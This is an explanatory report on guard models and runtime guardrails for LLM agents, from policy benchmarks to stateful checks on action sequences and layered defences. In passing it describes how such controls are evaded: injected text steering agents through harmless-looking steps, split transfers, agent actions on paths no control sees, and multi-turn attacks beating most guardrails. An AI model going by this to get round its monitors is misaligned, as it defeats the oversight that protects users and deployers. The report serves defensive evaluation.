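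On a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, however, LPG's accuracy was 72.2%, barely above DynaGuard's 71.8%. LPG did much better on the other main test, with 96.9%, but its training data included examples from that test's source. The problem with rule order is therefore better established than LPG's solution to it. A deployer can easily check for the problem by shuffling the rules in its own policy and counting how many verdicts change.

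Guard models for images have a similar weakness. A medical-education site may permit a picture that a family site forbids. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 265 images, nearly all of which were acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. People judged about 89% of cases correctly and GPT-5.4 about 68%. The researchers trained their own model on pairs of policies that required opposite verdicts on the same image, and it reached 78%.

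### SafePyramid: finding every broken rule

Zhang and colleagues, at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, published SafePyramid in June 2026. It contains 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including fraud, privacy and specialised advice. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the 3,000 policies contain 61,699 distinct rules.

| Level | Contents of the policy | Average number of rules | Average number broken |
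|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rules that a model can judge separately, about half of them on the right subject but not triggered | 16.1 | 5.5 |
| 1 | The same rules with exceptions and conditions | 28.7 | 6.3 |
| 2 | The same kinds of rules, rewritten with invented concepts and terms | 33.0 | 6.8 |

An exception can excuse something that another rule forbids, as in the case of Marta Ruiz, while a condition can forbid something that would otherwise be allowed. For example, the bank might add that if a customer mentions being under pressure, the assistant must involve staff before confirming a recipient's name. The reply "Yes, it does" would then be a violation if the customer had also written, "He's standing next to me and wants it now."

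The invented concepts at level 2 stop a model from relying on what it already knows about safety. No company writes its policies in wholly fictional terms, but many use terms they have defined themselves. For example, a bank's rule about "category C recipients" makes sense only to someone who has read the bank's definition.

The table shows how often four of the models found exactly the right set of broken rules.

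| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Zhang and colleagues rank GPT-5.5 first because it has the best average on a score that accepts some near misses. When only exact sets count, Claude Opus 4.7 did better at levels 0 and 2. GPT-5.5 refused to judge 7.9% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, and the scores leave these cases out. All these models were available by mid-2026, and newer ones may score higher.

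Exact-set scoring is much harsher than scoring a yes-or-no verdict. If a conversation breaks six rules, a model that finds only one of them can correctly answer "yes", but to get the set right it must find all six and flag no others. A model that judges each rule correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 rules right in 52% of cases (0.96¹⁶) and all 33 right in only 26%.

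The researchers also used a less severe measure. Of all the rules that either GPT-5.5 or the answer key listed as broken, they calculated the share that only one of the two listed. This share was 10.3% at level 0 and 30.8% at level 2, so GPT-5.5 often came close at level 0 but made many real mistakes at level 2.

A yes-or-no verdict is enough if the bank blocks any answer that breaks a rule. The bank needs to know every rule an answer breaks when different rules call for different responses. It might delete a competitor's name from an answer but send a suspected disclosure of customer data to its privacy team. If an answer contained both and the guard model found only the competitor's name, the disclosure would go out in the edited answer.

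Many errors came from matching words instead of meaning. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated statements the chatbot had quoted or rejected as ones the chatbot had endorsed. At level 1, models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, and overlooked details that ruled it out.

Giving the guard model one rule at a time, together with the parts of the policy that affect it, reduced the problem. The exact-set score of the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model rose from 2.0% to 42.3% at level 1, but only from 0.2% to 8.0% at level 2. This method requires a separate call for every rule. The bank would also have to work out which exceptions and conditions belong with each rule, which the researchers had done in advance.

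Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and three models voted on each label. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they sampled. Because one wrong label can spoil an entire case, labeling errors may account for some of the low scores. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well people do on the same task, so it is unclear how close to 100% even a careful auditor would get.

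### Are rules about emojis a test of safety?

Zhang and colleagues built SafePyramid partly because, in their view, DynaBench's rules often concern the form of an answer, such as "Never use emojis" and "Thank the customer when signing off". They consider checking such rules closer to ordinary instruction following than to enforcing a safety policy.

A business could reply that it needs a guardrail for its own policy. Hoover and colleagues make a similar case with Air Canada's chatbot, whose promise of a refund fell outside every standard category of harm. DynaBench also covers discounts, returns, privacy law and financial regulation, where a broken rule can cost a customer or a company money. An airline also has good reason to forbid its chatbot from adding a smiling face to a message about a bereavement fare, even though doing so may harm nobody.

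The reply justifies including such rules in a test, but it does not answer the objection to a single combined score. A guard model could gain points by detecting emojis and omitted thank-yous while failing to detect help with fraud. A buyer should therefore ask for separate results on rules about style, money and harm. Some style rules do not need a guard model, since a few lines of code can reliably find an emoji.

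### AdaGuard: rewarding the complete set

AdaGuard (Feng, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) is a guard model trained to name every broken rule. It also examines records of an agent's tool calls. The researchers started from Qwen3Guard and trained it on 10,939 examples with policies of up to 100 rules.

Many of the examples are variations on one another, in which the researchers changed only the policy or only the agent's behaviour. They also reordered and renumbered the rules, which addresses the weakness that Li and colleagues found in DynaGuard.

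After ordinary fine-tuning, Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward for the set of rules. An exact answer earns 1 and an unreadable one −1. A readable answer with the wrong set earns:

reward = −0.5 + F + 0.25S

F is twice the number of correctly named rules, divided by the number of rules named plus the number actually broken. S is calculated similarly but counts only rules named in the right order. If the assistant breaks rules 2 and 3 by revealing Marta Ruiz's balance and the guard model names only rule 2, F and S are both 0.67 and the reward is about 0.33. If the guard model names no rule, the reward is −0.5. The model can therefore learn to prefer a partial answer to none, and a complete answer to a partial one.

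The table compares the largest AdaGuard model with two others. AdaptiveSafety is Feng and colleagues' own test of 1,000 cases.

| Model | AdaptiveSafety, yes or no | AdaptiveSafety, exact set | DynaBench, yes or no | DynaBench, exact set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 89.5% | 77.1% | 76.8% | 70.7% |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion | 64.1% | Does not name rules | 80.1% | Does not name rules |
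| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 52.7% | 83.1% | 82.9% |

AdaGuard and DynaGuard each beat the other on the test that came with its own training data, so neither result is a good guide to how they would handle a bank's policy. AdaGuard's 77.1% on AdaptiveSafety is not comparable with the SafePyramid scores, because half of the AdaptiveSafety cases break no rule and the correct answer for those is an empty set.

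Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error a model tends to make, and this matters to a deployer. On AdaptiveSafety, AdaGuard missed 18% of violations and wrongly flagged about 3% of permitted cases, while GPT-5.2 missed only 6% but wrongly flagged about 42%. A bank might use GPT-5.2 to choose cases for staff to review, but could hardly let it block customers' requests.

Reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's exact-set score on DynaBench from 67.4% to 70.7%, but it made the 4-billion-parameter version slightly worse on AdaptiveSafety. Feng and colleagues did not verify the model's explanations, and they advise keeping human review for important decisions.

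### Persona Guardrail: listing what an agent is for

A policy can also describe what an agent should do and treat everything else as forbidden. Uber, the ride-booking company, uses this approach in a system it described in October 2026. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) calls the limit of an agent's purpose its "functional boundary". The policy for the bank's assistant might permit questions about balances, payments and mortgages, so a request for a wedding speech would be forbidden.

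A language model writes the list after examining the agent's code, instructions and tools. The guardrail then runs on real traffic without blocking anything, so staff can find legitimate requests that the list leaves out. A general-purpose model from the Qwen3 family receives the list with each message or answer and decides whether to allow it. When the agent gains a new function, staff edit the list, test it and approve the new version without retraining the model.

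Pal and colleagues tested different kinds of instructions on messages to and from four invented agents, one of them for banking.

| Instructions to the guard model | Attacks blocked | Out-of-scope messages blocked | Permitted messages wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| A list of forbidden requests | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| A list of permitted requests | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
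| The permitted list after one revision | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Both lists | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The list of forbidden requests did badly on out-of-scope messages because nobody can list every subject a bank's assistant should avoid. Using both lists caught the most violations but more than doubled the wrongful blocks. However, the test favours the permitted list because the researchers used the same list to decide which messages were in scope. A real customer may have a legitimate request that nobody thought to include, such as closing a dead parent's account.

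Uber also made the check fast enough to run on every message. The model produces a single token, "allow" or "block", and about 93% of its input is the same each time, so the system can reuse most of the computation. On one processor, the check took no more than about 61 milliseconds in 90% of cases. The smallest model available approved only 49% to 67% of ordinary requests in an earlier comparison, so speed did not justify using it. Pal and colleagues report that, in production, wrongful blocks were below 1% and missed violations were below 2%.

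Persona Guardrail checks each message separately and does not inspect the agent's tool calls. If a swindler persuaded a bank customer to request a €900 transfer, the request would pass the input check because it is within the assistant's purpose. The output check would examine the assistant's reply only after the transfer had been made.

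## Checks on an agent's sequence of actions

An agent can pass every check on its individual messages and tool calls and still break a rule over the whole task, either by accident or because of an attack. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an attacker can plant text in an email or on a website that leads the agent through a series of ordinary steps that together cause harm.

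Suppose the bank adds a rule that no more than €2,000 may leave an account in one day without staff approval. A scammer persuades a customer to move their savings to "safe accounts", and the customer asks the assistant to make three transfers to new recipients.

| Time | Transfer | Check on the single transfer (limit €1,000) | Total for the day | Check on the total (limit €2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
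| 10:05 | €900 | Allow | €900 | Allow |
| 10:20 | €900 | Allow | €1,800 | Allow |
| 10:40 | €900 | Allow | €2,700 | Hold for staff |

The check on single transfers finds nothing wrong with any of them. To enforce the daily limit, the bank needs a different rule:

hold if S + x > 2,000

Here S is the amount that has already left the account that day, and x is the new transfer.

### What the guardrail has to remember

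The formula is simple, but the guardrail needs several pieces of information to calculate S correctly:

- It needs every transfer from the account that day, including those from earlier conversations and from the bank's phone app. Otherwise a customer could reset the total by opening a new chat.
- It needs transfers still in progress. If S is €900 and the assistant requests two transfers of €900 at the same moment, each check calculates €1,800 and allows its transfer.
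- It needs to know which transfers failed, so that they do not use up the limit.
- It needs the time of each transfer and a definition of "day". If the total returns to zero at midnight, a swindler can take €2,000 at 23:55 and another €2,000 at 00:05.

This information should come from the bank's payment system, because the agent's own account of events may be wrong or manipulated. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guardrail that has mathematically verified rules and does not accept text in a tool's output as evidence. With such a guardrail, a payment reference that reads "approved by staff" would not release a transfer.

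Much existing software for enforcing policies doesn't keep a record of an agent's earlier actions. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) gives the example of Open Policy Agent, a widely used program that evaluates each request independently, so a company has to store the history somewhere else. Newer systems track history but may still handle totals poorly. *Tether* (2026) leaves counts of actions and rate limits for future work. Developers who want a rate limit in FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), have to track timestamps themselves.

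Rules about order are easier. In *Sapien* (2026), the guardrail permits a tool call only if the calls so far, plus the new one, form the beginning of a sequence that the policy allows. If every allowed sequence starts with a login, the guardrail will reject a transfer that comes first. *LEANGUARD* can also allow a change only once, even if the agent retries after an unclear response. At the bank, this would stop the assistant from paying the rent again when the first confirmation is slow to arrive.

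### The safe set

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, describe such rules with concepts from robotics. A robot's controller may choose good movements on average, but engineers often add a separate safety layer that overrides a movement likely to cause a collision. Ramnauth and colleagues propose treating a conversation or an agent's task in the same way, as a series of states:

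sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, ξₜ)

The state sₜ contains everything at step t that affects what can happen later. The action is aₜ, and ξₜ stands for things the system does not control, such as what the user does. The function f gives the next state. The safe set contains all acceptable states, and an action is allowed only if it leads to one of them for every possible ξ:

allowed actions in state s = {a : f(s, a, ξ) is in the safe set for every possible ξ}

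For the daily limit, the state is the total S, and the safe set contains every total up to €2,000. If S is €1,800, the assistant can send at most €200. A €900 transfer is allowed when S is zero but not when S is €1,800, so the guardrail has to check each action together with the current state. If the phone app might also make a €150 payment in the meantime, the assistant can send only €50.

A guardrail that permits only allowed pairs keeps the account within the safe set all day, except for transfers that staff approve. Ramnauth and colleagues contrast this guardrail with a classifier that detects violations but has no rule for intervening.

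Sometimes the guardrail also has to check what an action would make possible later. Adding a swindler to the list of known recipients moves no money, but it lets the next transfer of €1,500 avoid the check on new recipients. Ramnauth and colleagues suggest simulating a few future steps to catch such cases, as some safety systems for robots do.

The bank can easily add up transfers, but it cannot calculate how a customer will react to a language model's answer or whether someone is pressuring the customer. It also cannot list every acceptable state of a conversation. The guardrail therefore has to estimate the current state, the effect of the next action and the boundary of the safe set.

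In one example from Ramnauth and colleagues' Grounded Observer framework, a guardrail estimates a user's frustration at 0.82 and the empathy of a draft reply at 0.21, both on a scale from 0 to 1. At that level of frustration, the rule requires an empathy score of at least 0.50, with a tolerance of 0.05, so a score of 0.47 would pass. The guardrail rejects the draft and requires a new one. The researchers used the framework for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. They do not claim an absolute guarantee, because a wrong estimate can still let a bad reply through.

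A guard model can also learn to estimate the state. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a model that compresses the history into a set of numbers, predicts how the proposed action will change them, and scores the immediate danger and the risk that has built up over the task.

### How GuardAgent and ShieldAgent use written rules

Someone still has to turn the deployer's rules into checks on the agent's history. GuardAgent and ShieldAgent use language models for this.

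Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GuardAgent*, describe a guard that writes its own code:

1. The deployer writes its rules in ordinary language.
2. A language model reads the rules, the user's request and the log of the agent's actions, and plans how to check them.
3. The model turns the plan into code, using functions that the deployer has supplied. Stored examples from earlier cases guide both the plan and the code.
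4. Software runs the code and denies the action if it breaks a rule.

In tests on 316 questions about hospital data, where access depended on the user's role, GuardAgent with GPT-4 gave the correct verdict in 98.7% of cases. GPT-4 was correct in 97.5% when it judged the cases without writing code. On 200 web tasks with rules such as requiring a driving licence to rent a car, the figures were 90.0% with code and 82.5% without. The code evidently helped, but checking these rules mostly means comparing a user's role or profile with a single task. The tests therefore provide little evidence about rules that depend on a long series of actions.

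*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) takes its rules from whole policy documents. GPT-4o extracts the rules and translates them into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, such as "no transfer until staff have approved it". ShieldAgent groups the rules by action, so a transfer triggers only the rules on transfers. It then searches the agent's history for the facts each rule needs and runs code to check the rule.

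Some extracted rules may be wrong or unimportant, so ShieldAgent gives each one a learned weight. It uses these weights to estimate how safe it is to take the action and how safe it is not to. It allows the action unless the first estimate is lower than the second by more than a set tolerance.

The ShieldAgent researchers tested ShieldAgent and GuardAgent on two kinds of attack on web agents. ShieldAgent's accuracy was 90.4% and 91.7%, compared with 81.4% and 84.8% for GuardAgent. ShieldAgent wrongly flagged 5.6% and 4.0% of safe cases, and GuardAgent 14.3% and 10.7%. ShieldAgent took just over 30 seconds per case and GuardAgent about a minute. A customer might accept such a delay for a large transfer, but probably not for a balance lookup.

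Standard temporal logic describes the order of events but does not add up amounts. To enforce the bank's daily limit, ShieldAgent would need a tool that calculates the day's total and reports whether the new transfer would make it exceed the limit.

### LatentRiskBench: one action with two histories

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He et al., 2026) tests whether guardrails detect violations that depend on earlier steps. It contains 100 risky trajectories for business agents, each paired with a harmless one that ends with the same action. In one pair, the agent publishes a product update for a spring sale. The update has the required approval only in the harmless version. A guardrail that examines only the final action cannot distinguish the two versions.

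In other pairs, the difference is the data the agent has collected, the recipient, or whether the agent has strayed from the user's request. The researchers also included 54 risky trajectories as controls. In 24 of them, the final action itself reveals the violation, and the other 30 are short tasks with an obvious risk.

They used the following measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Action detection | Share of violations that an evaluator finds from the final action and the policy alone |
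| State detection | Share that an evaluator finds after working out the relevant state from the earlier steps and business records |
| State-reconstruction gain | State detection minus action detection |
| Constant-action specificity | Share of harmless twins that the state evaluator correctly allows |
| Residual risk | Share of risky trajectories in which a violation remains after the guardrail has acted |
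| Outcome violation rate | Share of risky tasks whose outcome breaks the policy |
| Task success rate | Share of harmless tasks completed with the guardrail running |

The state evaluator was GPT-4o-mini, instructed to give a verdict and list the facts relevant to the policy. It detected 96% of the 100 state-dependent violations, while the evaluator that saw only the final action detected 9%. The state evaluator also allowed 94% of the harmless twins, so it was not simply blocking the actions they shared with the violations.

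Cong and colleagues then compared guardrails:

| Guardrail | Outcome violation rate | Residual risk, short tasks | Residual risk, visible in the action | Residual risk, state-dependent | Task success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keyword rules | 42% | 50% | 92% | 100% | 98% |
| Rules for single steps | 10% | 13% | 76% | 100% | 98% |
| Rules for trajectories | 12% | 17% | 50% | 92% | 98% |
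| Language-model judge | 7% | 10% | 25% | 67% | 96% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60% | 67% | 92% | 100% | 99% |
| GuardAgent | 3% | 8% | 17% | 39% | 94% |

Rules that check one step at a time had a low outcome violation rate, 10%, but missed every state-dependent violation. The outcome violation rate differs from residual risk because it counts outcomes that an ordinary check flags as violations, while residual risk is assessed from the whole state.

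The rules for trajectories had access to all the earlier steps and still missed 92% of the state-dependent violations. Policies often refer to facts that someone has to work out from the recorded events. After two transfers, the bank's log contains "€900 sent" twice, but it does not contain "€1,800 sent today" or "€200 left". A rule that searches the log for a forbidden step finds none, because detecting the violation requires adding up the right transfers first. Cong and colleagues also tried a model that read the full history without first working out the relevant facts. This did not solve the problem either, though they give no figures for this test. GuardAgent did best of the guardrails, but 39% of these violations remained.

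The 87-point gain probably overstates the effect of working out the state. The state evaluator received business records, such as approvals, that the action evaluator did not, so part of the gain comes from having more information. Cong and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed the final actions to look harmless. Residual risk depends partly on the state evaluator's own verdicts, although these agreed well with human judgements. The table omits each guardrail's overall residual risk because the published totals fit the separate rates only if the state-dependent group contains 24 trajectories instead of 100.

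The researchers also audited four weeks of records from a company's marketing agent. The agent's outcome violation rate was 8% and its task success rate was 92%, but its residual risk was 61%. In one typical case, the agent was about to send a draft containing internal prices to an outside marketing platform. The audit took a median of 0.43 seconds and cost about $0.003 per action. Cong and colleagues suggest checking actions with outside effects before they happen and auditing less risky ones later or by sampling.

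### PolicyGuardBench: accuracy and delay

A smaller, specially trained model can judge trajectories faster. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes PolicyGuardBench, which was first released in October 2025 and built from 733 web-agent trajectories and 2,195 rules. It contains 59,997 rule-trajectory pairs, and the trajectory breaks the rule in 42% of them. In an example similar to the bank's daily limit, a shopping agent buys several items that are each permitted but together cost more than the $200 budget.

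A language model labelled most of the pairs, and people agreed with about 90% of the labels in a sample. Wen and colleagues trained PolicyGuard-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on part of the data and compared it with other models.

| Model | Accuracy | Delay per case |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B | 90.1% | 22.5 ms |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 90.5% | 305 ms |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.8% | 1,238 ms |
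| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 89.6% | 51 ms |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, without the extra training | 69.0% | 25.6 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42.4% | 175 ms |
| Llama Guard 2 | 57.5% | 40 ms |

PolicyGuard-4B was about as accurate as Llama 3.3 and more than 13 times as fast. Comparing it with Qwen3, the model it was trained from, shows how much the training helped. Llama Guard 4 scored about the same as a model that flags every trajectory would, and Llama Guard 2 about the same as one that flags none. These results are unsurprising because their developers trained both models to recognise harmful content.

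PolicyGuard-4B averaged 90%, and most of its errors were missed violations, often of rules about a running total or count. The daily limit is such a rule, so a bank would do better to calculate the total in ordinary code and use a guard model for rules that depend on meaning.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could judge a task from its first few steps. PolicyGuard-4B was right in 91.0% of cases after one step but 81.9% after five. Wen and colleagues suggest that the first step often reveals what the agent intends, and that later harmless steps obscure it. But a small Llama model that flagged few violations in the main test also scored 90.9% after one step, then fell to 56.9% after five. The high early scores may therefore mostly reflect how few violations had happened by then.

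When PolicyGuard-4B checked a working web agent's actions before they ran, the agent completed 16% of tasks without breaking a rule, up from 10%. That gain is much smaller than the model's 90% accuracy on recorded trajectories might suggest.

### guardscope: actions that no control checks

All these methods assume that the guardrail receives every relevant action. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured how often this is true. They identified 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. Besides calling a tool over the network, an agent might start another program, open its own network connection or schedule a task for later. They also analysed how a control's position affects which paths it can check.

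| Position of the control | Paths checked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| A gateway between the agent and its networked tools | 1 |
| A gateway that also handles calls to local tools | 3 |
| The permission system in the software that runs the agent | 5 |
| The core of the operating system, called the kernel | 13 |

Some other paths depend on how a company sets up the system. The second gateway design also blocks direct network connections without examining them. Kernel controls can reach the most paths but receive the least useful information. They can detect that a program opened a file, but not which customer or tool call was involved.

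To test this analysis, Toyoda and colleagues ran the same 15 actions under each design. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, so they could classify each action as checked, bypassed or prevented by something other than the policy. A permission system combined with Microsoft's gateway checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, including writing files and opening direct network connections, went ahead unchecked. A kernel control called ActPlane checked seven of those eight but none of the tool calls. Together the two would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, though the researchers did not test them together.

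The experiment covered only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 come from analysis. An action counts as "checked" if it reached a control, even if the control made the wrong decision.

The security principle of complete mediation requires verifying every access to a sensitive resource. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the basic principles for securing agents. FORGE can guarantee that forbidden actions cannot run only if every action passes through the check and the records of events are accurate.

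An unchecked path can also make later checks wrong. If the bank's assistant could run its own programs and one of them sent a €1,500 transfer request directly to the payment system, a guardrail that counted only transfers made through tool calls would still have S at zero. It would then allow another €2,000 in smaller transfers. The bank can prevent this by having the payment system keep the total and accept transfers only from the software that runs the check.

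## How guardrail errors are measured and what cannot be guaranteed

Three rates describe most of what a deployer needs to know about a guardrail's errors. Recall is the share of violations that the guardrail catches. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted items that it wrongly blocks. Precision is the share of its blocks that are correct. Precision depends partly on how common violations are. If they are rare, most of a guardrail's blocks can be wrong even when it has excellent recall and a low false-positive rate.

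### When violations are rare

Suppose the bank's assistant receives a million messages, and 1,000 of them ask for help committing fraud. The guard model catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with fraud | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Permitted messages | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

The guard model blocks 10,940 messages, of which 950 are violations, so its precision is about 9%. Roughly ten of every eleven customers it blocks have done nothing wrong. The general formula is:

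precision = rv / (rv + f(1 − v))

Here r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and v is the share of messages that are violations.

This problem may not show up in a supplier's test. If the test contains 1,000 violations and 1,000 permitted messages, the same guard model catches 950 violations and wrongly blocks 10 permitted messages, so its precision is 99%. The supplier could honestly advertise that figure even though the bank's precision would be 9%. To reach 50% precision on its own traffic with the same recall, the bank would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

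The bank could send flagged messages to staff instead of blocking them. At two minutes each, 10,940 messages would take about 365 hours to review. That might be feasible if the million messages arrived over a month, but not if they arrived in a day.

### Different thresholds for a bank and a laboratory

The table adds a higher and a lower threshold, both invented, to the example.

| Threshold | Violations caught | Violations missed | Wrongful blocks | Precision |
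|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| Medium | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Low | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. If a wrongful block costs €1 in staff time and goodwill, the high threshold is cheapest when a missed violation costs less than about €60, and the low threshold is cheapest when it costs more than about €1,000. The bank might therefore set a high threshold for its rule on competitors and a low one for fraud.

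A miss can do far more harm when an AI laboratory is trying to stop people from using its model to make a chemical weapon, and real attempts are much rarer than fraud. If ten in every million messages were real attempts, the low threshold would produce about 5,000 wrongful blocks for each attempt it caught. The laboratory could reasonably accept this, because one miss might contribute to many deaths.

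Even so, the laboratory cannot ignore wrongful blocks, which made Anthropic's first classifiers against weapons unusable.

### Two comparisons of guardrails from 2025

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that reducing missed violations always has a downside, such as more wrongful blocks, less useful answers or longer delays. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails, and their test included the company's own products.

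The researchers compared ten guardrails with four general-purpose language models, each of which judged messages under three prompts. Five sets of test prompts contained attacks. Five others tested whether the guardrails allowed legitimate requests, including harmless questions about medicine or law that might sound dangerous. The table gives some of the F1 scores, out of 100.

| Guardrail | Harmless prompts that sound harmful (PHTest) | Popular ChatGPT prompts | Attacks (WildJailbreak) | Long attacks | Delay on attacks |
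|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 100 | 99.5 | 16.2 | 77.3 | 0.07 s |
| Amazon Bedrock | 93.8 | 11.2 | 78.5 | 81.9 | 0.20 s |
| Enkrypt AI | 92.0 | 99.3 | 84.3 | 100 | 0.05 s |
| NeMo Guardrails | 92.8 | 90.0 | 91.7 | 84.0 | 0.69 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written reasoning | 85.7 | 97.2 | 89.5 | 76.9 | 8.6 s |

Azure's perfect score on harmless prompts is less impressive given its scores on attacks, because a filter that flags nothing would also score perfectly on harmless prompts. Bedrock had the opposite problem and blocked too many of the popular ChatGPT prompts. If all those prompts are harmless, its F1 score of 11.2 means it blocked about 94% of them. These results apply to the settings the researchers chose, and customers can adjust both products.

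No guardrail came first on every measure, but that does not prove that improving one measure always worsens another. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, as Sangfor's retrained model did for requests about gambling. Enkrypt's product also did well on both attacks and harmless prompts with little delay, a result that fits the company's marketing better than its hypothesis of a trade-off. Members of the same team had built three of the five attack sets, including the long prompts on which their product had its clearest lead, so results on other researchers' sets are stronger evidence for a buyer.

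Two months later, *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared thirteen guardrail configurations on security, efficiency and utility. It measured security by how many attacks got past the guardrail and how many produced a harmful answer. The two figures differ because the guarded model may refuse a request that the guardrail has let through. It measured efficiency by added delay and memory use, and utility by the false-positive rate.

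The tests used nine kinds of attack, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5. Only a 5, the most harmful and detailed kind of answer, counted as a successful attack. The table shows some results for Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters.

| Guardrail | Attacks that got past it | Attacks that produced a harmful answer | Harmful answers from the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% | 91% |
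| GuardReasoner, checking messages | 28.0% | 13.5% | 92% |
| GradientCuff | 26.9% | 14.8% | 64% |
| WildGuard, checking answers | 15.8% | 15.8% | 95% |
| Prompt Guard | 59.7% | 16.3% | 91% |
| SmoothLLM | 49.0% | 30.3% | 85% |

Determined attackers find more failures than fixed tests do. The strongest attack, X-Teaming, adapts over several turns of conversation and defeated most of the guardrails more than 90% of the time.

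SmoothLLM did worse on average than no guardrail, entirely because of one other multi-turn attack. Results also depended heavily on which model was guarded. Without a guardrail, the older Vicuna model gave harmful answers to 64.9% of attacks, and GuardReasoner reduced this to 15.6%. The same guardrail can therefore seem far more valuable when researchers test it on a model with weaker alignment training.

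The highest false-positive rate was 22.1%, from a version of SelfDefend tested on harmless prompts chosen because they sound toxic. On ordinary instructions, the highest was 8.3%, from GradientCuff. WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10% of the toxic-sounding prompts when it read only the user's message, but less than 5% when it also read the model's answer, although waiting for the answer added delay.

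Wang and colleagues combined their five measures into one score, and Prompt Guard ranked first even though it let through 59.7% of attacks. Delay and memory use make up two fifths of the score, which favors a small, fast model like Prompt Guard. A laboratory trying to keep its models from helping people make weapons would want a very different weighting.

Tests from 2026 add evidence missing from these two comparisons, such as refusal rates for real users and results on agents' actions and companies' own policies. Some of the newest work examines how guardrails perform together.

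### How much a second layer adds

Every safeguard misses something, so safety researchers recommend using several, an approach called defence in depth. In the usual picture, each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese, and harm occurs only when the holes line up. Researchers once looked mainly for a single dependable technique, an approach that *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls the "unitary model".

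The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes four layers of protection. Training makes the model less likely to cause harm, guardrails check it in use, later monitoring traces its outputs, and society prepares to withstand any remaining harm. For example, a government might control the sale of materials for biological weapons, so that a dangerous answer from the model is not enough to make one.

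The update reports that skilled attackers could still get past the safeguards of leading models about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%. A safeguard that stops 93% of single attempts may therefore offer little protection against someone who can keep trying.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider content filters very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but still vulnerable to some attacks. They found that attack success rates were falling but remained fairly high. They also found little evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses, partly because developers vary widely in how much they disclose.

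The 2026 edition describes defence in depth as "layers of independent safeguards". Independence greatly affects how many violations get through. If two layers each miss 10% of violations and their errors are independent, together they miss 1% (10% × 10%). If they miss exactly the same violations, the second layer catches nothing new and the combined miss rate stays at 10%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that everyone recommends layers without saying how much a layer helps.

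Engineers who work on physical hazards have a formula for cases in between. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, gives it for two barriers:

probability that both fail = c + (1 − c)q₁q₂

Here c is the probability of a common cause that defeats both barriers, and q₁ and q₂ are the barriers' failure rates when there is no common cause. Suppose 3% of the fraud requests to the bank use slang that neither of its two guard models recognises. If each model misses 10% of fraud requests overall, both miss about 3.5% of them, more than three times the 1% expected if their failures were independent.

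Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this effect on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The safeguards were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges.

| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
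| Text-matching rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two language models together missed almost five times as many violations as independence would predict, while the rules and the language model matched the prediction closely. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two language models, n is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. For the rules and the language model, n is about 2.1.

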